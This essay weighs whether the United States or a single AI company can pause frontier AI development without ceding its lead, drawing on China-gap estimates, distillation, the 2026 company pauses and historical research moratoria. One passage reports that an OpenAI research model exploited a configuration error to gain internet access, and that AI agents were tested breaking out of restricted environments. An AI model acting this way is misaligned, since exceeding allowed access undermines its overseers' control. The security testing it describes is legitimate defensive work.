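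A leader also has reasons not to use up its whole lead. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, developers take the fewest precautions when they are level, so a leader that stops until its rival catches up and then resumes creates the most dangerous kind of race. A leader that pauses early also has less time to pause later, when more capable systems may make a pause more useful. A country that wants to keep four months of a seven-month lead can stop for three months at r = 1, or six at r = 0.5. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she surveyed suggested that a larger lead was always better, which would mean that a leader is never far enough ahead to pause.

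A stop by one American company has a different effect from a stop by the whole country. Suppose the leading company is seven months ahead of China and two months ahead of an American rival. If it stops and r is 1, the rival takes over after two months. America's lead over China falls from seven months to five and stays there. Fear of China therefore gives a single company only a weak reason to continue. Its stronger reason is commercial, since stopping costs it more money when rivals are close behind. Their closeness also means that the world gains little time from the stop.

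### How far behind China is

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. More recent estimates are similar. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* puts Chinese models about six months behind.

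Developers' own claims are less reliable. The Chinese company Moonshot presented its model Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American ones. Chris McGuire reports in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint American and British government assessment placed it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The gap may be smaller on general measures. K3 is probably the strongest of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed by about four months since January 2026.

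All these figures are based on release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that American developers often keep their best models inside the company for months, while there is evidence that Chinese developers rush to release theirs. Its analysis therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes two gaps between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Epoch's seven months is backward-looking, because it can be measured from past releases. The arithmetic needs the forward-looking gap, which requires forecasting the follower's chips, talent and methods.

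The two gaps are equal only if the follower now moves as fast as the leader did over the same stretch of progress, which may no longer be true. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI reports. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A follower without equally good tools could need considerably more than seven months to match the progress the leader made in seven.

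### How much a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for the progress a follower makes more cheaply because a leader has gone first, as a cyclist meets less wind when riding close behind another. Followers copy efficient methods that the leader has proved, and they buy training data and practice environments months later at a fraction of the original price. They also pick up ideas from blog posts and conversations, and sometimes steal secrets.

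Just knowing that something can be done helps other laboratories do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough leads others to try to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories also followed OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, with similar models.

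Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the form of drafting with the most available figures. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. About 13 million came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. In September Anthropic reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. All these figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, and they measure how much the companies took, not how much their models improved. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

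The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to measure the effect in months. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, using limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. The remaining lead is close to the one Epoch observes. ChinaTalk thinks drafting as a whole saves China slightly more time than that, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

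The result is sensitive to the compute ratio. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total compute capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. RAND counted each country's compute for all purposes, including serving customers, so its figure does not contradict the institute's comparison of leading developers. But if every doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead, a ratio of six to one implies a lead of about nine months instead of 13, and drafting would explain only about two months of China's progress.

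The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. It says this steady gap fits a cycle of distillation and release better than independent invention. But the gap would also stay steady if both countries expanded their compute at similar rates, so it does not settle which explanation is right.

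These estimates measure a distance and r is a speed, so they allow only a rough calculation of r. If a stop deprived Chinese developers of 6.5 months' worth of help, they would need about 13.5 months instead of seven to reach the point where the Americans stopped, which makes r about 0.5. If they lost only two months' worth, r would be about 0.8. The higher figure is the safer assumption, because Chinese developers could still copy models already on the market and would keep what they had already learned. The loss would also happen only once, so they might return to their old speed after adjusting to it.

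American developers have meanwhile begun to cut off distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect people who harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the amount of data taken by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, China may fall towards 13 or 14 months behind while the Americans are still working at full speed. A later American stop would then slow China very little, so r would be close to 1 and China would still take 13 or 14 months to draw level. Combining the larger lead with an r of 0.5 to get 27 months would count the loss of drafting twice.

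### Whether America could slow down and stay ahead

ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, and that this strengthens the case for the United States to regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

One option is to restrict developers' resources, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than that share suggests. By the institute's figures, halving American compute would shorten the 13-month lead it provides by a little over three months.

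The other option is to let research continue but make developers test new models for longer before releasing them. If learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap would then stay much the same or widen. But capabilities would keep growing inside American companies, so longer testing would protect the public from badly tested products without giving researchers more time before the next dangerous system exists.

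ChinaTalk's conclusion depends on several assumptions, some of which could fail. One is that Chinese developers would not make up for scarce compute by being more inventive, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and efficient methods found in China spread to America too. Another is that China's chip shortage will last. By December, new American rules on rented computing power had made the shortage worse, and a person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute, according to Lin. But the same pressure gives China a reason to develop its own chips faster, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports.

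The conclusion is weakest for coding. ChinaTalk argues that this is where Chinese developers have gained most from following American ones, and where they are closest to them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding models less than others, because customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on those records. Coding is also the skill most useful for cyberattacks and for building the next AI system, so the average American lead may overstate the lead where it matters most.

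If all the leading American companies hold back, Chinese developers have fewer new models to copy, but if only one does, they can copy the others and r stays close to 1. ChinaTalk's argument therefore supports national rules much better than it supports a stop by a single company.

### What happened when companies held back in 2026

Anthropic kept Mythos, its most capable model at the time, from general release between February and June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. This is his own estimate, but it is consistent with the length of the delay and how close the company's rivals were.

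OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September it also stopped the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI later said it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards.

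OpenAI's rivals carried on while it paused. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A company cannot prepare a frontier model in two days, so the September release shows that Anthropic kept to its plans rather than speeding up to exploit the pause.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks and held some newer models back from general release, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt.

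If a company leads by two months and its rival keeps up its usual speed, the company loses about a fifth of its lead in an 11-day stop and about two-thirds in a six-week stop. Anthropic should have lost less than this, because its smaller-scale research continued and will recover some of the time. Investors did not seem worried. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

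Even the short pauses led to security work. During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and ways of reaching the internet, which the company says it fixed before training resumed. Outside confirmation is incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's repairs to them. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic says it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

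These cases show that a company can stop for days or weeks, use the time and remain among the leaders. They are poor evidence about longer stops, because nobody held back long enough for a rival to take a lasting lead.

### The case that stopping alone does harm

Nora Belrose's 2023 essay against a pause assumed that some countries would stay outside it and that AI there would improve somewhat more slowly than before, which puts r a little below 1. She objected mainly to who would do the work and under what conditions.

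Besides training and researchers moving abroad, she expected developers in the pausing countries to secretly train models on foreign computers. Governments outside the pause would invest more to leap ahead. Law-abiding companies would look for loopholes, such as building models with fewer parameters but using them more efficiently. Each of these would raise r. If foreign investment and talent increased it to 1.25, a seven-month lead would last 5.6 months. She also expected progress abroad to set a deadline for ending the pause, whether or not the safety work was finished.

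Recent experience partly supports her. The Institute for Progress estimates, according to Mint, that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute by renting it remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. Frontier developers can therefore work around national restrictions on a large scale. But the Americans noticed, and the new rules on rented compute are already delaying Chinese models. A company would also find it harder to hide a training run if its own government was looking for it. Belrose's worry is more serious for smaller projects and for long pauses, during which the necessary hardware becomes cheaper and easier to hide.

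Her second objection was the compute overhang, the jump in progress when a pause ends. The computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, better hardware alone would cut the cost of training a model to a sixteenth after ten years, but hardware would improve by only about 18 per cent in seven months and 38 per cent in 14. The real jump would be larger, because developers would also stockpile chips and find better methods. They could limit it by returning to full speed gradually, though Belrose doubts that governments would manage this well. The objection is strong against a ten-year pause but much weaker if the pause lasts no longer than America's lead.

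Belrose also argued that a pause would make safety research worse, because researchers learn by testing their ideas on capable models. Before 2020 they had no such models, worked mostly on theory, and made little progress. A pause at the level of GPT-4 might have led to the same problem. By 2026 this was less of a worry, since existing models gave researchers plenty to study. They could still run out of useful work during a long pause, and some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than today's.

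### The case that stopping alone helps

Supporters of a unilateral pause reply that the leader also shows its followers what works. They argue that if the United States stopped, other countries would have to make discoveries that they now copy, and the whole field would slow down. The estimates of drafting partly support this. Even at r = 1, a stop that ends before the follower catches up delays the frontier by the full length of the stop. If the follower depends on the leader at all, the leader loses less of its lead for the same delay. The delay is worthless only if nobody uses the time, or if the follower then takes over with lower standards.

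Some campaigners also argue on moral grounds that developers should not do dangerous work, whatever others do. This argument does not depend on who is ahead or by how much, but someone who judges a stop by its results will still want to know who would do the work instead.

The hope of setting an example is harder to assess. Amodei calls his version the "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that a careful practice is possible, then uses competition to spread it. Amodei says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and published risk analyses inform public oversight. Amodei also asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done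 so.

Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that applicants who want to fit in may exaggerate how much they care about a practice, giving other companies a false idea of what attracts talent. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less effectively. If so, a company that stopped and fell to second place would lose some, but not all, of its influence.

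So far, companies seem to copy one another's practices more readily than their stops. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit independent evaluators, although Mowshowitz says neither company has given them the full access it promised. OpenAI's pause in September followed a security failure of its own, and Anthropic's delay came two months later, so neither is clear evidence that one company's restraint caused another's. Competition can spread a practice that attracts staff and customers, but it discourages companies from copying a long stop, because they gain by working while the other company waits.

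The example has so far failed between countries. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called Amodei's September proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, believes China takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. However, the proposal would also have kept China behind, and no government has yet seen a rival country stop.

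## Earlier attempts to hold back a line of research

The claim that research cannot be stopped is about science in general, so evidence from other fields is relevant. Biology offers some of the best evidence, because scientists, funders and governments have repeatedly tried to hold back biological work they thought too dangerous or immoral. Five questions help compare these attempts with each other and with AI: how many actors could do the research, whether others could see it, what those who held back gave up, whether they had a substitute, and what people not covered by the restraint did.

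### Scientists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held back after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked laboratories worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the moratorium with rules that demanded stronger containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few altogether. The American National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed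 them within a few years, when the feared dangers did not appear.

Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. Compliance was easier because few laboratories had the skills, their members knew one another, and anyone who broke it would have had to publish the results to get credit for them. Nobody was yet selling a product, other experiments could continue, and the wait lasted only about seven months. Discipline weakened once there was money to be made. In 1977 a Californian team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly setting up a weapons programme that would use the same methods.

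Grace counts the moratorium as an example of people slowing a valuable technology for safety. But the field soon grew into an industry, so the moratorium is a better precedent for a short pause to write rules than for a lasting stop.

In December 2024, 38 scientists made a much more demanding appeal in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. The amino acids in the proteins of all known life are almost entirely left-handed and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed, while a mirror bacterium would have the reverse. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, warned that immune systems might not recognise a mirror bacterium and that few natural predators could attack it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

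The call has no legal force. At conferences in 2025, scientists largely accepted the aim but disagreed about which earlier steps to avoid. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image enzymes, objected to restricting work on mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs. Chemists can make many such molecules without a mirror organism, so researchers would keep most of the benefits if they never built one. No laboratory is known to have set out to build a mirror cell since the call. But the scientists who issued it thought such a cell was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up a result they could soon achieve.

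### When one government stops paying

The American limit on federal funding for stem cell research is closer to the case of one country stopping alone, and economists have measured its effects. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. They are controversial because obtaining them destroys a human embryo a few days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, 2012, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*). A laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating new lines or studying them. States, companies and charities could still fund all of this research.

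In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how much the policy reduced American research. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separating those by American authors from the rest. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, because counting stem cell papers before and after the policy could not separate its effect from the growth of the field and the spread of science to more countries. Both fields took off in 1998 after breakthroughs in the United States, but the policy covered only stem cells, and researchers could not easily move between the two.

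The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose American citations of the stem cell papers had doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and both had tripled for RNA interference. The ratio of American to foreign citations would have halved for stem cells and stayed the same for RNA interference, so the estimated American loss would be 50 per cent.

By this measure, American stem cell research fell 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. The decline began before the policy could have had much effect on publications. Furman and colleagues attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of that uncertainty from those of the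 policy.

The recovery was uneven. Over the whole period, output fell by about 33 per cent at the 25 leading American universities, which recovered almost completely after 2003, and by 46 per cent at other American institutions. In 2004 Harvard founded a stem cell institute that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. It had to keep this work physically separate from anything that federal money paid for. Not everyone could or wanted to do this. *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, in The Scientist, reported that Fred Gage of the Salk Institute was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources the separation took. Others worked with foreign colleagues. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell below the expected level only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell most.

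*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss to American research. American researchers contributed to 34 per cent of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, the same share as in RNA interference. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share rose after 2001, from 22 to about 30 per cent, while the share in RNA interference fell. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) reported a consistently high American contribution.

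These results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, only 42 of them from the first five years after the 1998 breakthrough. A sharp early fall therefore hardly affects the total, and the US share before 2001 is based on very few papers. Citations of the founding papers capture more of the early work. The United States most likely lost ground for about three years and then regained most or all of it.

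The restriction did more damage to the work it targeted. Moon and Cho found that the American share of research on deriving new cell lines fell significantly after 2001, while countries with permissive rules increased their efforts in that area. Vakili and colleagues cite another researcher's interviews in China, India and Brazil, in which interviewees said American reluctance had given their countries an opening. This supports Nora Belrose's prediction that governments outside an AI pause would invest more.

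Countries with stricter rules lost more than the United States did. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, as constrained by law or by strong cultural norms. Together they produced 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, against 28 per cent of other stem cell papers from the same years. Permissive countries produced 54 per cent of the embryonic stem cell papers and 43 per cent of the others. National restrictions can hold back research at home for years, but here the work continued elsewhere. None of the studies establishes whether progress slowed worldwide. Researchers could also use adult or animal stem cells, and from 2007 they could reprogramme ordinary human cells to behave like embryonic ones, which avoided the moral objection to using embryos.

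The US government used its control of research funding again in 2014, this time for safety reasons. Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural changes to watch for. In October 2014 the government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. The NIH halted about 20 projects and later exempted around half of them. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

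Only specialised laboratories could do this work, and the government could see much of it through grant applications. Those who paused gave up scientific knowledge and perhaps some warning of new pandemics, but hardly any income, and they could answer some of the same questions with weakened or partial viruses. The pause did not apply to laboratories funded by foreign governments. A Chinese team had published experiments with hybrid bird flu viruses in 2013, so researchers abroad already had the skills. Economists measured how much stem cell research moved abroad, but nobody appears to have done the same for this work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding of dangerous experiments until officials had written a stricter policy, which suggests that the earlier review had not settled the matter.

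### Two bans and the people who broke them

The clearest case of a rival continuing in secret is the Soviet Union, which kept developing biological weapons after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. Many countries could have made such weapons, and a weapons laboratory is hard to tell from a vaccine laboratory. Yet the convention did not provide for inspectors, who were later used to good effect in nuclear arms control.

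The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

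The rival that mattered most did continue, but that did not mean the United States should have continued too. Nixon had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so he gave up little that he needed. The convention also did some good despite the cheating. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by Jeffrey Heninger, notes that no country now openly has a biological weapons programme. For AI, the case is a warning about trust, because a government with no substitute for what it gave up would be in serious danger if a treaty partner cheated for 20 years.

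One person broke a widely shared norm on heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such editing feasible for many laboratories after 2012. An international summit in 2015 declared that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. He had kept the work from the public, though several foreign scientists knew of his plans.

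Chinese authorities punished He rather than treating his work as a national lead to exploit. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Grace points out that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. They hold back partly for moral reasons and partly because they lose little by doing so at present. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have healthy children by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. This restraint may weaken as the technique improves. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, while professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

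### What wider surveys have found

Two projects have looked beyond these six cases. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, often after contemporaries had thought them inevitable. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons designed to scatter "death dust", and the physicist Edward Teller never built the ten-gigaton bomb he wanted, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in all, many of which need further study.

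The motives varied widely. English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. In other cases the cause was cost, bureaucratic rivalry or doubt that the machine would work. Maas finds that worries about risk, treaties or public opinion were decisive in only a few cases. Some of his examples have simpler explanations. He says that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but batteries were also poor. His list is good evidence that people don't build everything they can, but weaker evidence that they can deliberately stop something they badly want.

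AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, set a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. By October 2023 it had investigated the three cases in the table below. The table's estimates of value come from the group's list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

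| Technology | What people may have given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local protest and memories of accidents |
| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

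Geoengineering is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the view that somebody always goes ahead. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to a large country at tens of billions or more. Several governments could afford it alone. None has done it, because too little research exists to show that the risks are small, and opponents have prevented much of that research. The taboo on research was fragile, however. After the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an article on the subject in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, according to Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023).

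Korzekwa also explains why regulators can resist such large sums. An ethics board that approves a trial gets the blame if volunteers die but little credit if the trial saves lives, so it has good reason to be cautious. Limits on use can also slow development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants, so companies had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

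His main doubt is whether the companies involved were really tempted, since a company has little temptation to resist when the benefit would go to the public. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from faster vaccines, but it is unclear how much of that would have gone to Pfizer or Moderna. The same applies to cleaner air from nuclear power, though electricity companies could also have saved a good deal of money.

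*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* draws a bolder conclusion from this work. Most of the historical pauses it considers lasted about 50 years, and ordinary institutions sustained them without the world police state that some critics of an AI pause expect. Heninger argues that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people and investors, and that when regulation destroys one, it usually does not reappear in another country. American nuclear power fits this argument reasonably well, since most new reactors elsewhere still use designs from before 1970. Stem cell research is a counterexample, because the work moved to permissive countries and found support from philanthropists and friendly states such as California. The difference may be that a stem cell laboratory needs millions of dollars, while a new type of reactor needs billions and a government willing to license it.

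### Technologies that nobody remembers

Nate Sharpe argues in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) that precedents like these prove that inevitability is a choice. One good example is enough to refute the claim that no research can ever be stopped. But it does not show how often attempts succeed, and the record is unreliable on that question in several ways.

Past restraint looks rarer than it was, for two reasons. The weapons that armies built are well known, while a proposal that officials quietly dropped gets little or no mention in histories. Maas adds that people who do come across an abandoned technology tend to assume it could never have worked.

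The way researchers gather cases makes restraint look more successful than it has been. AI Impacts found its examples by brainstorming and asking around, then chose the promising ones. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it cannot yield a success rate, because nobody has made a matching list of failed attempts. Those failures are easy to overlook because the technologies are now an ordinary part of life and few people remember the protests. Some restraints may also have failed without anyone finding out. An observer in 1978 would have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

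A fairer test would select technologies that scientists or officials have proposed holding back, before anyone knows the outcome, and follow all of them. These would include mirror life and AI. Until someone does this, past cases are most useful for showing the conditions in which restraint has held.

### How AI compares

Few organisations can do frontier AI training, an advantage AI shares with most of the biological cases in their early years. Such training is also easier to see than a weapons laboratory. Heninger notes that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a scheme in which states would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like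 one updating a search engine.

This advantage may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, the same model would need less than half a per cent of the original computation after five years, and AI would begin to resemble genome editing, which many laboratories can do. Heninger expects these efficiency gains to slow sharply during a long pause, because talent and money would go elsewhere. That is plausible if the pause is worldwide, but much less so if some countries carry on.

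The main difference between these cases and AI is that AI already has products, which earn companies tens of billions of dollars a year. Recombinant DNA had none in 1974, and mirror life has none now. Maas finds that states and companies have more readily held back alone when a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges that all these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Developers could keep selling existing models during a stop in training, which would protect much of their income for a while but would not reassure a government that fears a rival's next model.

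Restrictions on AI may also need to be more complete than earlier ones to succeed. Korzekwa observes that the harm from most earlier technologies grew with the amount in use, so a ban on nuclear power that stopped nine plants out of ten would remove most of the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, one violator would be enough to defeat a ban. The same is true of dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria. AI models are also easy to copy, and *The Closing Window* warns that containing dangerous systems once they exist may be prohibitively difficult. In this respect, the call not to create mirror life is closer than Asilomar to what opponents of superintelligence want.

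| Case | Who could do it, and how visible it was | What they gave up, and the substitute | What others did | What AI shares with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Few laboratories, visible through publication | About seven months; other experiments | Observed the moratorium, though a secret Soviet weapons programme was starting | Researchers who raise the alarm about their own work |
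| Stem cell funding, from 2001 | Few laboratories at first, then many; visible through publication | Federal money for new cell lines; private funds, adult and animal cells | Continued, and some invested more | Private money and willing rivals abroad |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Many states, easy to hide | A weapon of doubtful use; nuclear deterrence | The Soviet Union signed and cheated | Military value and fear of secret work |
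| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Specialised laboratories, visible to funders | Some knowledge of pandemic risks; safer experiments | Laboratories with other funding could continue | One accident could do worldwide harm |
| Heritable genome editing | Many laboratories, easy to hide | Little at present; embryo testing | One scientist broke the norm and China jailed him | Methods that become cheaper and spread |
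| Mirror life, since 2024 | Nobody yet; early steps visible through publication | Distant benefits; chemical synthesis | No known attempt to build a cell | A danger best avoided before the thing exists |

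## What an agreement to hold back would need

An agreement would be meant to change what rivals do by making each party's restraint depend on everyone else's. In an assurance game that could be enough, provided each party can see that the others have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma the parties would also need a way to catch cheats.

An agreement could deter cheating even if some violations went undetected. In the least dangerous row of the two-developer game, a joint stop is worth 6 to each developer, racing alone is worth 8 and a joint race is worth 1. Suppose one developer signs an agreement but secretly carries on, and the other has a probability d of finding out in time and resuming its own work. Cheating is then worth 8 − 7d on average, which is less than 6 if d is above about 29 per cent. That chance of detection would deter a developer that weighs its gains in this way, but it would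 not reassure anyone who thinks that a single undiscovered project could kill everybody.

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, have drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and his colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

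### What the parties would limit

The MIRI draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Parties would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper threshold is low enough that it would have ruled out training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a model dangerous.

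Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 could reach the lower threshold, above which training needs approval, in about a week. It would need about two years to reach the upper threshold, above which training is prohibited.

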